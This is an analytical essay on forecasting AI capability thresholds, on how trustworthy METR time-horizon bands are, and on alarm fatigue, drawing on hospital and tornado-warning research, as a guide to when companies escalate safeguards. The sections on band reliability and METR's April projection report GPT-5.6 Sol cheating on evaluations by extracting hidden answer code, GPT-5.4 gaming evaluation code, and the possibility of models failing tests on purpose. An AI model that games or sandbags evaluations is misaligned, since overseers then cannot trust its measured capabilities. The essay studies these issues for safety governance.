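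A binding commitment to pause can bring the company's choice closer to the public's when the harm is severe. Suppose the company must stop training whenever it reaches a threshold without the required safeguards, and that such a pause costs it $70 million. A late escalation would then cost the company $90 million, nine times as much as a false alarm. Its best trigger would rise from the 67th percentile to the 90th, close to the 91st that is best for the public in the severe case. In the invented example, the company would order safeguards 3.4 months earlier.

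The commitment has this effect only if the company expects to keep it. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards during Astra's development, and the company held back training until it had put new requirements in place. Anthropic may have been reasonable to withdraw its earlier commitment, given its concern about rivals, but doing so also removed one of its financial reasons to prepare early.

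## Whether the uncertainty bands can be trusted

A company that escalates at the 95th percentile expects to be late 5% of the time. It will be right if its band is calibrated, meaning that outcomes exceed the published 95th percentile 5% of the time. So far there is little evidence that the bands around AI projections are calibrated.

### What a published band covers

METR's band for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covers only errors in the measured horizon and the fitted growth rate. METR called this a "within-model" projection because it takes the method's assumptions as given. It hoped to consider a wider range of uncertainties in future.

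The most important thing the band leaves out is probably a change in the trend. In the invented example, the horizon doubles one and a half times in the six months it takes to build the safeguards. If growth became twice as fast today, the horizon would double three times in those six months, and the median projection would be 32 hours instead of 11.3, just below the old upper bound of 35 hours.

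Another source of error is weak elicitation, which means failing to get a model to show its full ability, for example because it lacks suitable tools. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes using its own supporting software, but below one hour using OpenAI's Codex software on a slightly different set of tasks. An evaluator who had only the Codex software would have placed the model at least 1.4 doublings too low, and redrawing the tasks at random would not have revealed the mistake.

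Tests also become saturated, meaning a model passes nearly everything in them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it passes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so its estimate of 12 hours had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

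When a model scores near the maximum on many benchmarks, the uncertainty band widens, and its upper end may rest on guesswork. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task Astra can do without first writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. The short-answer benchmarks alone gave a median of 7.2 hours and no upper limit. The analysts then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the median to 23 minutes and the upper limit to one hour. The assumption is plausible, since Astra failed many much shorter puzzles, but the one-hour limit came from that assumption rather than from test results.

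A band around the indicator also leaves out uncertainty about where the threshold belongs. Suppose the developer's 16-hour threshold is a guess with a standard deviation of one doubling. Combining this with the projection's standard deviation, also one doubling, gives √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 doublings. The chance that the model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready is then 36% today instead of 31%, and a company using the 95th-percentile rule would be late 12% of the time instead of 5%.

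The scale itself may be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks hardly get harder for AI models between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed most of this easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes. By Lee's figures, the horizon doubled about every 6 months over that period. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 it doubled about every 3.4 months, if the reading for Opus 4.6 is roughly right. Growth sped up while the steps were getting harder, so the underlying acceleration may be larger than the chart suggests.

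### Errors that all the readings share

Testing more models makes a company's uncertainty band more accurate only by reducing errors that differ from one measurement to the next. METR notes that the errors in its measurements are highly correlated, since much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and every model is tested on the same ones.

Suppose each reading has an error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, made up of a shared part of 0.4 and an independent part of 0.3. After *n* readings, the error left in the level of the trend is roughly:

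√(0.4² + 0.3² ÷ *n*)

The error is 0.43 doublings after four readings and 0.40 after a hundred. If all of it were independent from one reading to the next, it would be 0.25 after four and 0.05 after a hundred.

Errors shared by all models distort comparisons between models less than comparisons with a fixed threshold. When METR dropped seven faulty tasks, the horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28%. The growth from one to the other stayed the same, but both models moved about a third of a doubling closer to any higher threshold. If horizons double every 4 months, the projected date of crossing that threshold moves 1.4 months earlier.

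The errors do not always cancel. In January 2026, METR revised its test suite and increased the number of tasks lasting 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 11%, so the ratio of Opus 4.5's horizon to GPT-5's fell by 28%. The revision therefore changed the measured growth as well as the level.

Averaging also can't remove an error that usually goes in one direction. Tests mostly underestimate what a model can do on the tasks they contain, as they did with GPT-4 Turbo before it had better tools. A model may also fail a test on purpose. METR found no sign that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had done so, but described its evidence as weak.

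Tests can still overestimate what a model can do elsewhere. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that projections from METR's tests greatly exaggerate the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

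METR's latest results support part of this argument. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff thought none of the AI evaluations that the models designed were useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

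Naam's objection is strongest for thresholds about automated research, where success depends on judgement. It is probably weaker for hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack worked and developers can train models on the result. A company should not assume that the two errors offset each other, because their sizes will differ between capabilities.

### METR's projection for April 2026

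METR's upper bound for OpenAI's models was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. The table shows METR's later readings, including two for Anthropic's models.

| Model | METR's report | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, later corrected | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 5.7 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
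| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | June 2026 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | June 2026 | Over 270 hours | – |

GPT-5.4 is the closest match in date. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report by Smith, gives its METR result as 5.7 hours, or about 13 hours if METR counted cheating as success. Both figures are below the bound, though 13 hours only just. The lower figure is close to the 5.4 hours that METR's slower trend implied.

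The revised suite makes the comparison less exact. If the revision raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 55%, as it did GPT-5's, the equivalent upper bound on that suite would be about 21 hours.

METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists GPT-5.5 as unmeasured. That leaves GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR's projection allowed for OpenAI using models internally for 60 days before release, so a model from late June is a fair test of a bound for late April. But METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

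Sol stayed below the bound when cheating was counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and far exceeded it under either alternative rule. METR warned that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It thought Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, partly because of OpenAI's other benchmark scores and partly because of the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge the model, but if the trend helps decide which figure to believe, that figure is not an independent check on the trend.

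The two Anthropic models show how quickly a bound on one company can stop describing the industry, though they do not test METR's projection, which was for OpenAI, and METR measured them on the revised suite. METR's original figure for Claude Opus 4.6, as AIgazine reported it, was 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and the figure is now 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable range.

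On balance, METR's bound probably held for OpenAI's models. But this is a single outcome, and nobody measured it well enough to be sure.

### Projections that proved too slow

Other projections have done worse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, first estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. It later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and subsequent models exceeded that faster trend too. Under the first estimate, task length grows 2.8-fold in a year, compared with 5.9-fold under the second.

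The Astra analysis lets us check an earlier forecast by the same researchers. *Think Fast* (2026) gave a median prediction that the horizon without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The researchers tested Astra in September 2026 and estimate that its horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. One overshoot does not discredit a median forecast, but the 30-minute level may have arrived three years early, and even their lowest estimate for Astra, 8 minutes, is above the 2028 figure.

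The trend seems to have changed at Anthropic. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and found that the company's pace of progress had nearly doubled. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the trend line steepened around October 2025 ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). That was about a month before METR published its projection for OpenAI, which assumed there would be no such break.

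The data included three internal models more capable than any released to the public. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could have taken the change for a single jump rather than a lasting increase in pace. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. An outside analyst may therefore publish an uncertainty band that the company's own data already contradict.

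In all these cases, AI progressed faster than projected, which suggests that the usual bands are too low as well as too narrow. But the cases are not a random sample, because a projection that proves too slow attracts more attention than one that proves accurate. Naam's evidence shows that projections about real work can also be too fast.

### How many outcomes a test needs

The simplest way to test a band is to record each projection before the outcome is known and count how often outcomes exceed the stated percentile. If the band is accurate, about one outcome in 20 should exceed the 95th percentile. The table shows how little an unbroken run of outcomes below that percentile would prove, assuming the outcomes are independent and the company makes two projections a year.

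| Projections, with no outcome above the 95th percentile | Time needed | Chance of this if the true rate is 5% | Chance of this if the true rate is 20% | Highest plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 2.5 years | 77% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 5 years | 60% | 11% | 26% |
| 14 | 7 years | 49% | 4% | 19% |

The last column shows how often outcomes could exceed the upper bound and still leave a 5% chance of such a run. After five successes, the company could not rule out that outcomes exceed its upper bound 45% of the time, nearly as often as they would exceed a central estimate.

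If a band is calibrated, two or more of five outcomes will exceed its 95th percentile only 2.3% of the time. A company could therefore learn within three years that its band was bad, but it would need much longer to show that it was good.

Recording the percentile at which each outcome lands gives more information than counting how many outcomes fall outside the band. Suppose five outcomes all fall between the 85th and 95th percentiles. None would count as a failure, but if the bands were calibrated, five outcomes in a row would land above the 85th percentile only about once in 13,000 tries.

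Making projections more often adds less evidence than it seems to. If a company makes a new six-month projection every month, one unexpected breakthrough will make several of them wrong at once. An analyst can also test a method on past data by withholding everything after a given date. This gives more outcomes to check immediately, but analysts usually choose their method after seeing the history, so the method will tend to look more reliable than it is.

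The outcomes are uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.6's interval from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, which is wider than the 3.3 doublings between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the projection in the invented example. With measurements this imprecise, an analyst often could not tell whether an outcome had exceeded the bound.

### Testing forecasts on small models

Researchers can collect many outcomes quickly by training very small models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) did this for induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern by finding where it occurred before and copying what came next. Induction appears abruptly during training, shortly after the model develops a component that tracks the preceding word. Howe used the component's appearance as an alarm for induction.

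He trained 30 models with identical settings but different random starting points. He also trained 15 models in which induction could not form, either because the training text had no repetition or because the network had too few layers. These 15 let him measure false alarms.

The precursor typically gave 975 training steps of warning, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the model's overall error in training ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe used half of the 30 runs to measure how far the forecasts missed, then set an interval wide enough to cover 90% of those misses. The interval was 300 steps wide and contained the outcome in all 15 remaining runs.

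He then fixed the rule before testing it on new settings. It was right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different invented language.

The method failed two further tests. In a language where tracking the preceding word is useful in itself, the alarm went off falsely in all 10 blocked runs. Howe fixed this by also requiring an early sign of induction in the model's behaviour, and the combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs across the study. In the second test, changing how fast the models learned, or how much text they processed at each step, stretched the gap between alarm and ability by up to about 2.3 times. The ability still tended to arrive at about 1.19 times the alarm's training step, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio. The new interval was right in all 5 runs at another learning rate.

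Across all four checks, 39 of 40 outcomes fell inside their intervals, which is good evidence of calibration in this setting. Howe describes the false-alarm rate as certified, but zero false alarms in 33 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The failures are at least as informative, because an interval that had passed two tests with its settings fixed in advance would have failed as soon as the speed of learning changed. A six-month projection fails in much the same way when the trend changes.

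The study did not test the bands that AI companies use. One author ran it on one simple ability, using two-layer networks that he trained on a single graphics card. Most dangerous capabilities have no known precursor, and a company that trains one very large model has no blocked runs for comparison. The warning would also be short, since 15% of a three-month training run is about two weeks and some safeguards take months. Still, a company could adopt the method for its own projections by setting the rule before the outcome is known and publishing every miss.

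### What a wrong band does to each rule

The next table gives the chance of a late escalation under each rule in the invented example, assuming the company publishes a standard deviation of one doubling. The 80th percentile is the trigger a company would derive from a cost ratio of 4 to 1.

| What is wrong with the projection | Central estimate | 80th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
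| Nothing | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| True standard deviation is two doublings | 50% | 34% | 21% |
| Median is one doubling too low | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Growth doubles in pace on the day the rule triggers | 93% | 74% | 44% |
| Median is one doubling too high | 16% | 3% | 0.4% |

A band that is too narrow doesn't affect a rule that escalates on the central estimate, which is an advantage when nobody can measure the band's width well. But the rule leaves no margin for weak elicitation or a trend faster than projected, and there is more evidence for these errors than for any others.

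The upper-bound rule gives more protection in every row, but often much less than it is supposed to. A company that thinks it is accepting a 5% risk may be accepting 21% or 44%, and METR-style reassurance that no action is needed becomes less reliable in the same way. If the median is too high, the rule triggers even earlier than intended, which adds to the burden of false alarms.

If the band is wrong, the percentile chosen under the cost-based rule will not match the company's cost ratio. For example, if the true standard deviation is twice the published one, a company with a ratio of 19 to 1 will act as though its ratio were only about 4 to 1.

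The company should therefore correct the probability before applying the cost ratio, by widening the band to account for what the calculation omitted and shifting the median if past projections have erred in one direction. With so few outcomes, the correction will rest largely on judgement. The company should publish it separately from the fitted band, so others can see how much of the upper bound comes from data.

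## Whether frequent alarms stop being heeded

An upper-bound rule produces many false alarms even when the projection's uncertainty band is accurate. If directors learn to ignore them, the company loses the rule's main advantage, which is a head start.

### Early alarms and wrong alarms

When the 95th percentile first reaches the threshold, the chance of a crossing by the projected date is 5%, so 19 in 20 such alarms will be false. A company that picks the 95th percentile because a late escalation is 19 times as bad as a false alarm has accepted 19 false alarms for each correct one.

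But when the trend is rising, most of these alarms are early rather than false. In the invented example, the median crossing comes about 12.6 months after the 95th-percentile alarm, which is more than twice the time needed to build the safeguards.

| Trigger percentile | False alarms for each crossing by the projected date | Months from alarm to median crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1 | 6.0 |
| 80th | 4 | 9.4 |
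| 90th | 9 | 11.1 |
| 95th | 19 | 12.6 |
| 97.5th | 39 | 13.8 |

The chance that the model has crossed the threshold is 5% six months after the 95th-percentile alarm, about 45% after a year, and between 78% and 91% after 18 months, depending on how fast the uncertainty grows. An alarm is wrong in a stronger sense if growth stalls, but even if the doubling time lengthened from 4 months to 7 on the day of the alarm, the model would still cross after about 22 months.

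The number of false alarms also depends on how the company counts them. Suppose it makes a new six-month projection every month and growth follows the trend exactly. The first seven projections to trigger the rule will be false alarms, because the dates they project to fall before capability crosses the threshold, and the next six will be correct. A director who counts each projection separately will see seven false alarms in a row before the first correct one, while a director who treats them as one continuing alarm will see a single warning a year ahead of the crossing.

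Tracking more capabilities produces more alarms. If twenty independent projections each show a 5% chance of crossing a threshold, and each sets off an alarm, then on average one threshold will be crossed by the projected date. The chance of at least one crossing is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The board would be right to think that a crossing is likely, even though any given alarm is probably false.

Real capabilities are unlikely to be independent, because general improvements in AI tend to raise many of them together. If they were perfectly correlated, there would be a 5% chance of crossing all twenty thresholds at once and a 95% chance of crossing none. The board would then usually see twenty false alarms together, which could damage its confidence more than the same number mixed in with correct ones.

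### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Intensive care units use alarms most heavily, with monitors tracking each patient's heart, breathing and blood oxygen. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false. Nurses faced an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some ignored alarms or turned them off when they should not have. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Food and Drug Administration attributed deaths to this "alarm fatigue". The Joint Commission made safer alarm systems one of its national goals for 2014.

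An alarm can also be accurate but useless. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* gives the example of a brief dip in a patient's oxygen level that needs no treatment. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms call for any intervention. Capability alarms often turn out to be false, because the capability hasn't arrived by the projected date, but are still a good reason to start building safeguards.

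*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* attributes alarm fatigue to overload, which desensitises staff, and to distrust of the alarms' accuracy. Overload is unlikely for a company's board, because twenty projections updated every month would produce at most 240 alarms a year, about as many as one intensive-care patient's monitor produces in a day. Distrust is the greater danger because it can develop after only a few alarms.

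### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are a closer comparison, since people receive a few a year and have time to decide what to do. About three-quarters of US warnings are false alarms.

The strongest evidence that frequent false alarms matter comes from tornado casualties. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). After controlling for other factors, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings, so they could only infer that this was the reason.

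In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 residents by telephone soon after 17 weather events, most of them tornadoes. The odds that a resident had taken protective action were about 18% lower for every 10-percentage-point increase in the county's false-alarm ratio. Yet residents did not seem to know their local ratio. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the actual ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result, and only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part.

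A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed about 4,160 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people reported taking action. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely also notice more of the false ones. 44% agreed that false alarms made them more critical of later warnings, but 58% agreed that false alarms made them more likely to listen and follow directions.

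This study may have missed a real effect. The county ratios averaged about 87%, and around 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, so the study had few places with accurate warnings for comparison. Respondents also reported their behaviour from memory, sometimes long afterwards. Together, the three studies suggest that frequent false alarms probably weaken the response to tornado warnings somewhat, but not that people stop responding altogether.

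### Experiments with advice and probabilities

In the 1980s, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect, the idea that repeated false alarms reduce trust. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tests whether giving fewer false alarms, or giving the probability along with the advice, reduces the effect. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the experiment in full.

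Students played the manager of a road company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised students whether to salt. It advised some to salt at a 10% chance of freezing, and others only at 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of the students with advice also saw the probability. The table shows the results for the 354 students whose answers LeClerc kept, with each decision valued by its expected cost.

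| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Average cost per night, advice only | Average cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

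Students who had only a temperature forecast had average costs of $1,084, the same as those whose advice came with the most false alarms. Following the 20% advice every night would have cost $920. Students given advice alone achieved about a fifth of that possible saving, and those given advice with the probability achieved more than half. Raising the trigger from 20% to 30% made no statistically significant difference to costs, trust or how closely students followed the advice.

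Salting every night without looking at the forecast would have cost $1,000, and every group that saw only advice did worse than that. Students also lost trust in the advice quickly. In an earlier version of the experiment, where about 60% of the computer's calls for salt were false alarms, they followed the advice for an average of only three nights.

The experiment tested false-alarm rates from 53% to 68%. Under an upper-bound rule set at the 95th percentile, the alarm is false 95% of the time when it first goes off, and the cry-wolf effect could be much stronger at that rate.

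Accurate warnings can lose their influence too. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. For half of them, protection cost 75 tokens, so paying made sense only when the chance of a loss was above 75%. In those rounds, students who saw only advice paid 62% of the time, compared with 88% for those who saw only the probability and 82% for those who saw both. Students who saw only advice ignored more than a third of the calls to pay, although each call had at least a 75% chance of being right.

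Wrong forecasts in earlier rounds made students less likely to pay, especially those who had only advice. Bolton and Katok thought that advice without a probability sounds certain, so people lose more confidence in it when it turns out wrong. In a second experiment they explained to some students how they had worked out the advice, but this was no substitute for showing the probability.

### What carries over to a company's board

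These studies covered nurses, the public and students, not AI companies. They show that false alarms can weaken a response, but we can't use their numbers to estimate how many false alarms a board would tolerate.

A board has the advantage that it can ask what caused an alarm. LeClerc cites research in which drivers tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. Ordering safeguards is also a rare and deliberate decision, more like evacuating before a hurricane than silencing a monitor. Field research he reviews suggests that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again.

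A board has more trouble than a hospital finding out whether an alarm was right. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) could have nurses check 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against stored recordings, but a capability projection has no recording to check. In the invented example, directors would wait more than a year for the crossing, and some might have left the board by then.

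Directors may also want to believe that an alarm is false. Ignoring one might save a company months of delay and a great deal of money, far more than a resident saves by ignoring a tornado warning. After two or three false alarms, an executive who wants to release a model has a credible argument for releasing it.

People who issue warnings can also become hesitant. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, notes that emergency agencies may delay a warning or play down its severity because they worry the public will tire of the message. An analyst whose last alarm was false might do the same by choosing a slightly slower trend. This is one reason to fix the trigger percentile and the projection method in advance.

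Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on their early alarms, but their public accounts don't describe a long run of false ones. Outsiders therefore can't tell how either company would respond to a new alarm after repeated false alarms.

### Giving the probability and grading the response

Showing the probability is the remedy with the best experimental support. A notice to the board could state that there is a 5% chance of reaching the threshold within six months, that the company agreed to act at 5%, and what the agreed action is. If the threshold is not reached in that time, the forecast has not failed, because the board was told this was likely.

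The drawback is that a 5% chance can sound like no danger at all. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worth the money when the chance of freezing was 17% to 23%, but in that range students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature. An upper-bound alarm goes off at a much lower probability. Probabilities also worked less well than advice for the other half of the students in Bolton and Katok's game. These students could buy protection for 25 tokens, so they should have bought it whenever the chance of a loss was above 25%. In those cases, students who saw only the probability bought it 78% of the time, compared with 87% for those who got only advice.

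One way around this is to report how much the risk has grown. In the example, the chance of a crossing within six months would have risen about sixtyfold in the half year before the alarm, from about 0.08% to 5%. LeClerc warns that relative figures like this can make people too cautious, so a board should also see the 5%. The probability is also only as reliable as the band used to calculate it.

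Matching the response to the probability, as in the ladder of responses set out earlier, makes false alarms less burdensome. If a 5% chance leads only to more testing, a director who sees 19 false alarms has ordered 19 rounds of tests instead of 19 sets of safeguards. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* describes a similar approach in hospitals, many of which downgraded alarms from "crisis" to "advisory" or turned them into silent messages.

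A lower-grade alarm is easier to ignore, however, and a company could keep an alarm at the testing stage long after it should have escalated it. It would help to specify who must act at each level and the probability at which the next level begins.

### Keeping alarms on and recording what happened

Keeping an alarm on until someone formally clears it would prevent the miscounting described above, because the board would see one alarm lasting a year instead of a series of monthly failures. It would also stop measurement error from switching the alarm on and off. In the example, an error of half a doubling moves the estimated date of the alarm by two months, so one low test score could switch it off even though the underlying trend had not changed.

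To clear the alarm, the company would have to give a reason, such as a better test or several months of slower growth, and someone outside the team that wants to release the model should approve the decision. This makes the company less flexible, since it may keep precautions in place after the danger has lessened, and if the band is very wide, the alarm may never clear.

A record of past alarms would help directors judge the next one. In the tornado studies, people without such a record badly misjudged the false-alarm ratio. Lim and colleagues' respondents put it at 39% on average, less than half the true figure. Trainor and colleagues note that the National Weather Service, which issues the warnings, has no mechanism for telling the public that a warning was a false alarm, or why.

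For each alarm, the company should record the stated probability, the projected date, the response, its cost, and when the model crossed the threshold, if it did. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that nobody can judge the skill of a warning that has no time limit, so if the model crosses the threshold after the projected date, the company should count the alarm as false by that date but also record the later crossing. If twenty alarms each had a stated probability of 5%, one crossing by the projected date would be a good result, but it would look terrible in a record without the probabilities.

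Being open about how often alarms are false could backfire. People may heed tornado warnings partly because they think the warnings are more accurate than they are, and an honest record would remove that reason to heed them. A board that sees nothing but false alarms for two years may lose patience even if the record matches the stated probabilities exactly. It would still be better off than a board relying on memory, because it could check whether the alarms had been early or wrong.

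### Lowering the trigger percentile

The most direct way to reduce false alarms is to wait until a crossing is more likely. American tornado forecasters have done this by setting a higher bar for issuing a warning, and as a result they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter had found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties about equally, which suggested that the Weather Service could not save lives by trading one for the other.

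LeClerc's experiment shows the same trade-off. Raising the trigger from 20% to 40% cut the number of false alarms from 29 to 8 but increased the number of freezing nights without a warning from 2 to 11. Hospitals that widen the limits on their heart-rate alarms also make the alarms less sensitive, and *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* points out that they have done so without follow-up data on safety.

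For the developer in the invented example, moving from the 95th percentile to the 80th would reduce the false alarms from 19 per crossing to 4. It would also lose 3.2 months of warning and raise the chance of a late escalation from 5% to 20%. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how often the board would ignore the earlier alarm. Suppose that when directors ignore it, they act only once the central estimate reaches the threshold, which makes the company late half the time. If they heed the 95th-percentile alarm with probability *h*, the chance of being late is:

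0.05*h* + 0.5(1 − *h*)

If the board always heeded an 80th-percentile alarm, the company would be late 20% of the time. The 95th-percentile rule would make it late less often than that as long as the board heeded its alarms more than two-thirds of the time.

The cost ratio should also include lost credibility, which Du Plessis and colleagues count among the harms of a false positive. If a late escalation is 19 times as harmful as wasting a response on a false alarm, and each false alarm does as much harm again by weakening the board's trust, the ratio falls from 19 to 9.5 and the best trigger falls from the 95th percentile to about the 90th. In the example, this shortens the warning by a month and a half. A company that wanted to set the trigger much lower for this reason would need evidence that its directors had begun to ignore alarms, and it should try showing them the probabilities first.

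## What a very wide band does to a decision

An uncertainty band can stretch from harmless levels of capability to levels far past the threshold. A band this wide can stop a company from acting, either because people argue that nobody knows enough to justify a response, or because an upper-bound rule calls for action for so long that the company starts to ignore the rule or repeals it.

### How width changes the chance of a crossing

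Widening a band usually makes a crossing more likely, because the threshold usually lies above the median and a wider band puts more of the probability beyond it. Six months ago, the developer in the invented example would have projected a median horizon of 4 hours for today, two doublings below its 16-hour threshold. With that median, the chance of reaching the threshold would have been 2.3% if the standard deviation were one doubling and 15.9% if it were two.

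| Median projection | Chance of crossing, standard deviation of 0.5 doublings | 1 doubling | 2 doublings | 4 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Under 0.01% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 31% |
| 11.3 hours | 16% | 31% | 40% | 45% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 98% | 84% | 69% | 60% |

The exception is when the median is already above the threshold, as in the last row. A wider band then makes a crossing less likely because it puts more probability below the threshold.

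Whether the median is above or below the threshold, widening the band moves the chance of exceeding the threshold towards 50% but never past it. Uncertainty alone therefore cannot justify a response that needs a chance above 50% when the median is below the threshold, or rule out one that needs 50% or less when the median is above it. A company whose cost ratio is 1 or higher has no reason to cancel an escalation just because the band around a median above the threshold has widened.

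A wider band also raises the expected harm if harm grows with the overshoot. Suppose harm is zero below the threshold and rises in proportion to the number of doublings above it. With a 4-hour median, increasing the standard deviation from one doubling to two raises the chance of crossing the threshold about sevenfold and the expected harm about twentyfold. With a 32-hour median, the same increase lowers the chance of crossing from 84% to 69% but still raises the expected harm by 29%.

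These figures assume that the band widens equally in both directions on a log scale. If analysts have become less sure only about how much growth might slow, the upper half of the band and the chance of a crossing stay the same.

### Uncertainty as a reason for delay

Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, they should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage is possible. Opponents of environmental regulation have often argued for waiting until the science is more certain.

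This demands less than the strong precautionary principle that Sunstein criticised, because it rules out one excuse for inaction without requiring action. A company that followed it could still decide that a 2.3% chance did not justify the cost of building safeguards, but it could not decline to build them because its projection was uncertain.

In *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*, Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson (2008) argued that calls for certainty are often a tactic. Most scientific findings are probabilistic, so an industry that can make regulators wait for proof may postpone a rule for decades. Their exploratory review of past disputes does not show how often this happens. An AI company could delay more easily than the industries they describe, because it makes the projection itself and has no regulator to persuade.

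*Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues, 2014) shows that greater uncertainty about warming means greater expected damage if each extra degree does more harm than the last. It extends the argument to disagreement among experts. The overshoot calculation above uses the same logic. But the result does not determine how much to spend on preventing the damage, and waiting can still be the better choice if a response is expensive enough.

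A stronger argument for delay is that better evidence may arrive soon. The strength of this argument depends on how good the evidence will be and whether the company will have it in time.

### A rule that never switches off

A very wide band can also make an upper-bound rule unworkable. If the standard deviation in the invented example were four doublings, the 95th percentile would reach 16 hours when the median projection was 10 minutes. The rule would call for escalation 26 months before the central-estimate rule. A company could keep testing for two years, but it could hardly hold back every model for that long, and its directors might start to ignore the rule's warnings.

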